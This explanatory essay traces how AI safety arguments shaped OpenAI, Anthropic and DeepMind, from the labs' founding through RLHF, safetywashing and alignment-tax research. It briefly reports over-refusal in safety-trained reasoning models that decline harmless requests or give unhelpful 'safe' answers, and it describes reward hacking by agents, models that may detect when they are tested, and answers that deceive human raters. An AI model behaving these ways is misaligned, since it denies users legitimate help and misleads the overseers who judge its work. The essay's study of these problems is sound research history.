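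Musk also had more personal reasons. He had reacted badly when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. He was still bitter about losing DeepMind, and Mallaby suggests that if Musk couldn't build AI himself, he wanted nobody to build it. Fear of AI and dislike of a rival both gave him reason to back a new lab, so OpenAI's founding isn't clear evidence that safety arguments alone moved anyone to act.

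The same distrust soon divided OpenAI's founders. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that he had feared Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, yet the structure he wanted for OpenAI could let him become a dictator himself. Musk left the board early the next year.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising that, to avoid a race, it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of when this would apply was if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

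OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI, and to help it instead, is one of the boldest commitments any lab has made, but OpenAI kept the power to interpret it. OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values, was careful enough and was close enough to AGI, and it didn't have to explain a decision to keep competing. The promise also required nothing of OpenAI in 2018, when few people thought anyone was two years from AGI. A year later OpenAI created a capped-profit company under its nonprofit board and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which had good reason to oppose helping a competitor. When Anthropic's and Google's models caught up with OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI kept competing. That didn't break the promise, because matching OpenAI's models isn't the same as being close to AGI, but it suggests that any leading lab would be reluctant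 to declare that a rival had won.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had also given its nonprofit board legal control of the company, so that the directors could put the mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, used that power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman had recently tried to remove one of the four, Helen Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

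Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. According to press reports, the board asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI. Amodei declined. The proposal was the nearest OpenAI came to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, though the board didn't present it as an application of the charter. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

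Just after winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had taught Sutskever, still said he was proud that his student had fired Altman (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*).

A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors told employees very little of this at the time. Her account makes safety more relevant, but the episode should not be treated as an attempt to stop a dangerous model.

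The episode shows that a board's legal power is of little use if the staff and the main computing supplier can leave together. A board that had evidence of immediate danger and was willing to publish it might keep more of its staff, though nobody has tested this. It would still need computing power to run the models and someone to pay for it.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

The people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had done much to make OpenAI's models more capable. Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he and several future co-founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They did this work partly because they thought a safety-minded team at the front could take the time to make its models safe before anyone released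 them.

That plan depended on OpenAI holding back and on other people not copying the work. OpenAI did delay the full release of GPT-2 by about nine months, but outsiders could use the published description to train their own version. With GPT-3, OpenAI began offering commercial access about two weeks after publishing the research.

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they didn't believe it was focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. After several years near the top of OpenAI, he had far more standing there than Yudkowsky had with Goertzel, but he too gave up on direct argument.

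Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman that the race to the top was about arranging things so that "all of us can be the good guy", rather than about being the good guy oneself. Once rivals copy a responsible practice, the lab that started it loses its advantage and has to find another, but the industry has improved.

His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for years without a commercial use, and he said other companies then took it up, some because Anthropic had inspired them and some because they didn't want to look less responsible. Interpretability is at least a specific practice that outsiders can check for. But Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's work on it, had already studied it at Google and OpenAI, so it would probably have spread to some extent anyway. The safety frameworks that several labs adopted after Anthropic published its own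 in 2023 are a more important case.

The theory works only if rivals care what the careful lab does, so the lab has to stay near the front. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in March 2023. It wrote that safety research needs large models and that the company must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But too much caution, it said, would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the best.

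Tallinn had the same doubt when he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation". Instead of joining the board himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of the Singularity Institute, who served until 2024. Anthropic later gave the power to elect most of its directors to a trust whose members hold no stock in the company. Critics point out that the trust has chosen technology executives with no notable record of concern about catastrophic risk, including Reed Hastings of Netflix.

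### The charge that safety-minded people sped AI up

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was deeply unfashionable, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was partly teasing a critic, and the claim is exaggerated. Yudkowsky contributed nothing to the neural networks that made these companies possible, and in 2013 he hadn't noticed how successful those networks were becoming. But the part about DeepMind is well supported, because Legg and Hassabis did meet Thiel through the institute's circle. The part about OpenAI is plausible, since Altman should know what influenced him, and his 2015 email starts from the same fear that Yudkowsky had been spreading. Together these points show that Yudkowsky helped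 particular builders begin earlier, or with more money, than they otherwise might have, but not that AGI research would have stopped without him.

The release of ChatGPT is more troubling for the idea of leading by example, because it involves a lab that was actually being careful. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a capable chatbot, Claude, but Amodei decided not to release it. Futurism describes that decision as part of the company's carefully made image. Tallinn said Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. Then OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch and, according to Mallaby, hurried ChatGPT out in response on 30 November 2022.

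Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. If the account is right, Anthropic held back its own product but did not slow its main rival, which reacted to what Anthropic might do, so a safety-minded lab can speed up a race without releasing anything.

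Many early supporters also believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the race forward. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei left Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, with the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and similarly understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones.

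In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its peers on most of the common tests of AI systems. A critic replying to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release, contrasted this announcement with what Moskovitz had understood and accused Anthropic of lying about its plans.

The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke a public promise. The post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes the idea as Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, not a hard public commitment. Some Anthropic employees recalled it as a priority at the time, and one researcher said that, before joining, he had understood only that the company would think carefully about each release. Plans may also have changed after ChatGPT. In April 2023, a leaked fundraising document showed that Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025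 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Still, the private impressions reassured people who were deciding whether to fund, work for or publicly support Anthropic, and the company did little to correct those impressions. It could have told Moskovitz plainly if it had only ever intended to be thoughtful about releases, or told the people who had relied on the earlier plan if it had changed its mind.

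Tallinn didn't think his own strategy had worked. In April 2023, after putting more than $100 million into over a hundred startups, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He complained that people at the labs worried in private but publicly avoided steps that would address the problem. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train them.

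### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the labs reply that others would have developed the technology without them. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company had built its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. Tallinn makes a similar argument about his investments. He thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised the same money from ordinary investors, perhaps on better terms. He also spends profits from AI on safety work, and expects that money to matter most if AI advances quickly.

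He concedes that having investors known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, a cryptographer with a long-standing interest in AI risk, declined to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. Such approval might be worth more than the money to a lab that depends on attracting safety-minded researchers.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that Google would have done it all anyway. After GPT-3, Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to spend much more on language models, and the company treated them as an emergency only after ChatGPT succeeded. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, because so much of the book traces the race to Altman and Musk and has nothing to do with China. The reviewer adds that countries more hostile to each other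 than the United States and China have cooperated over nuclear weapons.

Another defence is that if everyone worried about catastrophe refuses to work at a frontier lab, the lab can still hire people who aren't worried, and they will make its decisions. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left it for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, which outsiders have little chance to do. The argument is good for some jobs, but weaker for work that mainly makes models more capable, and weaker still for founding a lab, because that also adds a competitor.

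*Anthropic AI made the right call* also defended the release of Claude 3 Opus on economic grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best models, it could charge high prices, and investors would know whom to fund. With several comparable companies, investors have to divide their money and expect lower profits. This could slow a race if total investment stayed about the same. But in the following years investors gave very large sums to several labs at once, so competition doesn't seem to have deterred them.

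### Evidence that could settle it

Both sides could be right about the direction of these effects and still disagree about their size. An invented example shows why the argument about timing matters so much. In it, AGI arriving in 2040 would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of earlier arrival would add one percentage point because researchers would have less time to prepare. If a new safety-minded lab brought AGI forward by two years, it would have to reduce the risk by more than two points, through its own care and its effect on rivals, to be worthwhile. If AGI would have arrived on the same date anyway, almost any good influence would make the lab worthwhile.

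The most useful evidence would be records of what companies had planned before a rival acted. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff were told to release a chatbot in mid-November 2022, when the company was already preparing to launch GPT-4 early the next year. GPT-4 came out in March. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for it, the decision brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by about three or four months. That matters, but it is much less than the several years that some critics attribute to the safety-minded labs as a whole. To support the larger figure, those critics would need to show that Google and the other companies had no serious plans to scale up language models before OpenAI did.

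Showing that safety-minded people influenced builders requires different evidence, namely decisions that would have gone another way without them. The delay of Claude in 2022 is a good candidate, because Anthropic probably gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. DeepMind's ethics board would be another if Google or DeepMind could point to something it had changed. It would also help to know whether rivals copied the careful lab even when doing so hurt them, and whether the careful lab kept its promises as it grew. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to hold to such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

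## How did safety become an ordinary subject in machine learning?

After 2014, most safety-minded researchers gave up asking builders to stop and began offering them research problems. Two developments made this easier. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the mailing lists' arguments to a much larger audience, and Musk, Altman and Bill Gates were soon citing it. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was also advancing quickly. Burden notes that this progress gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, and that much more experimental work followed. The field was still tiny, with fewer than five people working on alignment full-time in mid-2014, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015).

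### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included Tallinn, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Conn (2015) puts attendance at about 80. AI builders helped organise the conference as well as attending it. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft.

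The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) opened with talks on law, economics and the future of AI. It left the possibility of an intelligence explosion until the second afternoon, when Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The organisers kept journalists out and asked people not to repeat each other's remarks without permission, so researchers could voice doubts about their own field without being quoted in the press.

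MIRI's representative had expected to spend the Puerto Rico conference answering objections. Instead he found that people quickly agreed that "many challenges lie ahead" and wanted to work on them together. His account comes from a post announcing a fundraiser, and people who dismissed the subject had little reason to attend. Still, the reception was very different from the one Yudkowsky had been getting ten years earlier.

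### A letter almost anyone could sign

The conference produced an open letter. By 11 January, its signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The total number of signatories later passed 11,000.

The letter in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It says AI might help end disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that they must do what people want. It refers to "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and never mentions extinction or superintelligence. The more worrying material is in an attached list of research priorities, which draws heavily on MIRI's work.

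Yudkowsky signed the letter, and so did Goertzel and Hibbard, who had disagreed with him for years. LeCun signed too, although he doesn't worry about human extinction. So did Jen-Hsun Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use. They could all agree because the letter contained no specific demands, such as a budget for safety research or a delay to a particular project. People could sign it whether they worried about superintelligence or faulty self-driving cars.

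The signatures are therefore very weak evidence that builders had changed their minds. They were more useful as a signal to other people. A doctoral student who wanted to work on safety, or anyone seeking funding, could now point to the signatures of the heads of several major laboratories.

### What Musk's money paid for

Within days, Musk promised $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers had called safety important and that he agreed with them. He needed little persuading, since he had spoken at the conference and was already warning people about AI. But the letter helped turn his worry into a grant programme with respectable applicants. Nearly 300 applied, and 37 teams shared about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy.

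The projects ranged from teaching machines human preferences to keeping people in control of weapons. Open Philanthropy called the funding round the field's first formal request for proposals and was pleased with their quality. But it found deep learning, the approach the leading labs favoured, somewhat under-represented. One possible reason is that the organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew.

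Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made safety research look more legitimate, but didn't know by how much. It had also become more concerned about researchers who relabelled their existing work as safety research without changing it.

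### Asilomar

In January 2017 the institute held another conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to restrict some genetic experiments. The AI researchers agreed on 23 principles but did not restrict any research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of the participants supported each principle.

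Some of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) were bolder than the 2015 letter. They call for strict controls on AI that improves itself, and for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But they don't define corner-cutting or assign anyone to check for it. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, acknowledged that builders had plenty of incentive to race. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, said the idea that superhuman AI might arrive very soon was a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

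The blogger Scott Alexander attended and described the meeting in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). A speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought most of the principles were platitudes, but that the conference had convinced everyone present that everyone else valued alignment research, whether or not they did. His account suggests that this was the meeting's main benefit, since that belief would have been enough for the postdoc and his professor to stop hiding their work.

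### Five problems and a cleaning robot

People who no longer had to hide their interest in safety still needed something to work on. At the 2013 strategy meeting, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had agreed that a precisely defined problem would attract more researchers than a general warning. Three years later, Steinhardt helped to write a paper that offered five. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explained them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

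- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
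- **Distributional shift.** It learns to clean offices, then goes to work on a factory floor where the same habits are dangerous.

Most of these problems had been raised before. The robot that blinds itself is a milder version of Yudkowsky's example of AIXI guarding its reward button. The paper also describes how a system in a new setting may make bad decisions without any warning, which resembles his "silent catastrophic failure." It mentions the shutdown problem only briefly, though that problem had occupied much of the end of the 2013 meeting.

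The language had changed, though. The paper defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, which could describe a problem in almost any branch of engineering. It argues that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It puts MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and describes MIRI's work as more philosophical. The change was partly a matter of presentation. Amodei and Steinhardt had both argued with Yudkowsky in person, and the paper says that practical research should help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

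It also gave readers somewhere to start. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But that robot might also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had stood still, though standing still isn't always harmless, as when the robot is holding a heavy box.

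"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that its five problems would become more important as systems improved, but a researcher could work on the cleaning robot's problems without accepting that prediction. The paper didn't settle the old argument about whether weak systems reveal the failures of strong ones.

The link between the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and *Concrete Problems* is unusually clear. Co-authors Christiano and Steinhardt had both attended, and the paper's acknowledgements show that a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano. Amodei had helped to review the grant proposals. The paper might well have appeared without the grant, since he and Olah worked at Google Brain. Eight years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) used the categories and the robot example from *Concrete Problems* to introduce the subject.

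### How RLHF works

The most influential answer to one of these problems came a year later from OpenAI and DeepMind, two competing labs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and colleagues, 2017) addressed how to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game. That works badly for a task like scrambling an egg, because it is hard to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. A person could watch and score every attempt, but the program may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues trained a second program to predict what the person would say:

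1. The agent acts, and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward predictor learns from these choices, and the agent then trains on the improved predictions.

The three steps run at the same time. The predictor gives each clip a total reward, and the method turns the totals into a probability. If clip A has total *a* and clip B has total *b*, the chance that the person prefers A is

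exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

If the predictor gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 88%. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the predictor so that it rates clips like B more highly. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, hiding the real score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the robot tasks. The games were harder, and the agent failed to pass the first level of Q\*bert with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded the agent for getting closer to other cars before it had learned to pass them.

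They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without having to define a backflip mathematically, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

The experiments also produced a small case of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Asking people for comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

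### Why the labs adopted it

The 2017 paper begins with a practical problem. Many useful tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and solving that problem would let builders use reinforcement learning much more widely. The introduction also cites Bostrom's warnings, but readers didn't have to share his concerns to have a good reason to try the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then proposed learned rewards as a research direction for aligning AI agents in general.

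The method became commercially important when OpenAI applied it to language models. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make it a better assistant, developers usually first train it on examples of good answers. People then compare several of its answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score well. They also penalise it for drifting too far from the original model, since it might otherwise produce strange text that the reward model scores highly.

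In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Any company that sells a language model would want that result, whatever it thinks about extinction. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, Anthropic used it for Claude, and Google used it for Gemini. Meta used it for the chat version of Llama 2 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Developers have since changed the recipe, sometimes replacing the human judges with an AI or doing without a separate reward model, but training on preferences became a standard part of making a chatbot. (Whether it also made models worse at some things is a question about its cost.)

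RLHF did very well on the four tests of success. Builders changed what they did, their papers cited the earlier work, rivals followed, and the practice survived fierce competition because dropping it would have made the product worse. But the adoption of RLHF is almost no evidence that builders had accepted the argument for safety. Meta is the clearest example, because it used RLHF even though its most prominent scientist publicly rejected the fears that had helped motivate the research.

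### Did it mainly speed AI up?

Some safety-minded people think this success was a mistake. They argue that safety researchers' work on RLHF made language models pleasant enough to sell, which helped bring in the customers and investment that paid for more powerful models.

Christiano answered in a January 2023 essay. He had worked on RLHF because it was the simplest plausible way to train a system on goals that people can judge but can't write down. He thought researchers needed to get it working before they could make much progress on harder cases, where people can't tell whether an answer is good. He accepted that it made AI more useful, but thought its effect on the pace of progress was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. Holding it back might also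 have led people to underestimate their models and caused a more sudden jump when they found out what the models could do.

The claim that somebody else would have done it is fairly convincing. The 2017 paper lists earlier experiments on learning from human ratings and comparisons, going back to at least 2009, so the basic idea already existed. Christiano and his colleagues made it work with deep learning, on much harder tasks. The claim about imitation is weaker. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred models trained with RLHF to models of the same size that had only imitated good answers. That doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF, and Christiano thought a chatbot trained only on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

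From the arguments on both sides, I think that RLHF probably made useful chatbots arrive a little sooner, and that nobody has good evidence for how much sooner. The benefit is just as hard to measure, because it depends on whether experience with RLHF helps researchers control systems whose work people can't check, which was the part of Christiano's case furthest in the future.

### Safetywashing

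The same problem affects how researchers measure safety. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a study called "Safetywashing", their word for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They gave dozens of language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely this score matched the same models' results on tests that researchers described as measuring safety.

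Scores on several well-known safety tests were very closely correlated with the capability score. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and for ETHICS, which tests its moral judgement. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. A lab could therefore improve its results on these tests just by building a more capable model, and then announce that the model was safer.

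Scores on tests of social bias, and of resistance to being tricked into giving harmful answers, correlated much less with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. The study recommended that safety researchers report these correlations and focus on problems that greater capability won't solve by itself.

This is good advice for deciding where to put scarce money and people, but the correlations support only limited conclusions. A more truthful model may be safer even if truthfulness improves without special effort. The labs with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case part of the correlation reflects their work. And a pattern among models from 2024 might not hold for later ones, especially if they can detect when they are being tested. The study shows that a high score on some safety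 tests is poor evidence of extra safety work, but not that the work was useless.

### What builders will adopt without being persuaded

The history of RLHF suggests that a safety idea can spread without persuasion if it fixes a fault that customers notice, and if a company can copy it from a published paper without much delay to a launch. RLHF met both conditions. Penalties for side effects have been far less successful in commercial chatbots. The Asilomar principle on avoiding races was even less useful to a company acting alone, because a developer that slowed down to follow it could lose customers to one that didn't.

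This supports part of Zuckerberg's argument that labs already have a commercial reason to align their systems. But RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of, and people can approve of a wrong or deceptive answer if they can't see the problem. A builder would have to pay for protection against such answers on the strength of an argument or laboratory evidence, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had asked of Goertzel in 2003.

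## Was safety as cheap as its advocates said?

RLHF spread because it improved the product, which encouraged some safety-minded researchers to think that perhaps a company could be careful without giving up much. Whatever it did give up would be its alignment tax, a term that Wiktionary traces to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: getting builders to accept it or doing research to lower it. Builders would not need persuading if research lowered the tax far enough.

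But people who call safety cheap can mean quite different things:

- Safe models perform as well as unsafe ones. Researchers at Anthropic claimed this for large models in December 2021 and April 2022, and researchers at OpenAI made a more cautious version of the claim in March 2022.
- Safeguards cost little to run. Anthropic claimed this in 2026 for the filters that check conversations with its models, a year after its first version had turned out to be expensive.
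- Caution costs little time or market share. Hardly any safety-minded researcher has claimed this outright. The Anthropic team came close in April 2022, when it wrote that there was little reason to deploy models without alignment training. Zuckerberg's argument that customers want aligned agents also points this way.

Some of the best-known advocates of safety expected it to burden developers. In 2017 Yudkowsky published an article called "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, wanted low alignment taxes because he thought companies wouldn't accept high ones. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), he divided these taxes into lost performance, development costs and delays to release. He warned that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive.

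### Early results on performance

The first claim that alignment barely affects performance was based on a very light intervention. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave language models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and polite AI. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as writing computer code, presumably because it confused them. The largest models did about as well with it as without it, and the researchers called their loss in performance "negligible". They also warned that a prompt might teach a model only to seem honest.

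OpenAI's test was more demanding. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used answers and rankings from 40 contractors to apply RLHF to GPT-3 at three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. On requests like those from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

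At the largest size, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each being the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Training on the contractors' answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. But Leike's rough guess was that all the work on InstructGPT, including researchers' time and payments to contractors, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

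InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on a common-sense test but still lagged on translation and two reading tests. The team called RLHF a "low-tax" technique, which fairly described these results.

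But the tax was low for making a model follow instructions, which isn't the same as making it avoid harm. When the researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The advantage disappeared when they left out that instruction, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They asked some contractors to seek help with ordinary tasks and others to provoke harmful answers. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no". RLHF made small models considerably worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but models with 13 billion and 52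 billion parameters did better than before when the tests included no worked examples, and about as well as before when they did. The training also improved the programming of models that already specialised in code.

This was good news for the labs, since they mostly wanted to sell large models. Someone who had tested only small models would have been too pessimistic. But the comparison was generous, because a raw text predictor is bad at answering questions and almost any training in answering them is likely to raise its scores. Bai and colleagues also found a conflict that tests of knowledge don't measure. When they trained a reward model mainly to recognise helpful answers, it did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and the reverse was also true. When they put too much emphasis on avoiding harm, the assistant gave safe answers that didn't address what the person needed.

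### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

By 2025, builders were training models to reason at length before answering. These models were already useful before safety training, so it could damage much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, using two sets of examples. One set of 1,000 examples paired each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, from SafeChain, used long reasoning. The researchers then tested the model on competition mathematics and difficult science questions.

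| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but they cut its reasoning score by nearly half, to below its level before the model had learned to reason. The training took about ten minutes on eight chips. A safety measure can therefore take little computing and still badly damage performance, which a builder told only about the computing would not expect.

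SafeChain caused a smaller loss but gave less protection. A second reasoning model's score on the science test fell by only one percentage point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model's score fell by eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that two simple training recipes produced it. Training the model on the same short thought 1,000 times probably taught it to stop thinking, which a company could easily notice before release. The researchers also defined harm rather broadly, and wanted the model to refuse a request for the Spanish equivalent of "the f word".

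Other researchers soon tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several of their methods, such as taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

### When does a trade-off exist?

Freezing some parameters helps only if safety and reasoning depend on different things inside the model. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes this condition geometrically. A language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in certain other directions makes the model better at particular tasks.

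If the safety direction is drawn as an arrow of length one, his tax rate is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the space that contains all the capability directions. With a single capability, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. If they are at right angles, the rate is 0 and training can make the model safer without affecting the capability. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 if the directions are the same.

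The tax rate also determines how much safety a builder can gain while holding every capability fixed. Training can move the model only a limited distance before changing it too much, which limits the possible safety gain. The share of the maximum gain that a builder can get while holding every capability fixed is the square root of one minus the tax rate. That share is about 87% at a tax rate of 0.25 and 50% at 0.75.

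A high tax rate doesn't necessarily mean that safety reduces capability. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is the same whether a step towards safety damages a capability or improves it. If the two directions coincide exactly, safety and capability improve together. Young allows for such a "negative tax", which is one possible explanation for the higher scores that Bai and colleagues reported. A builder would need to know the sign of the overlap as well as its size.

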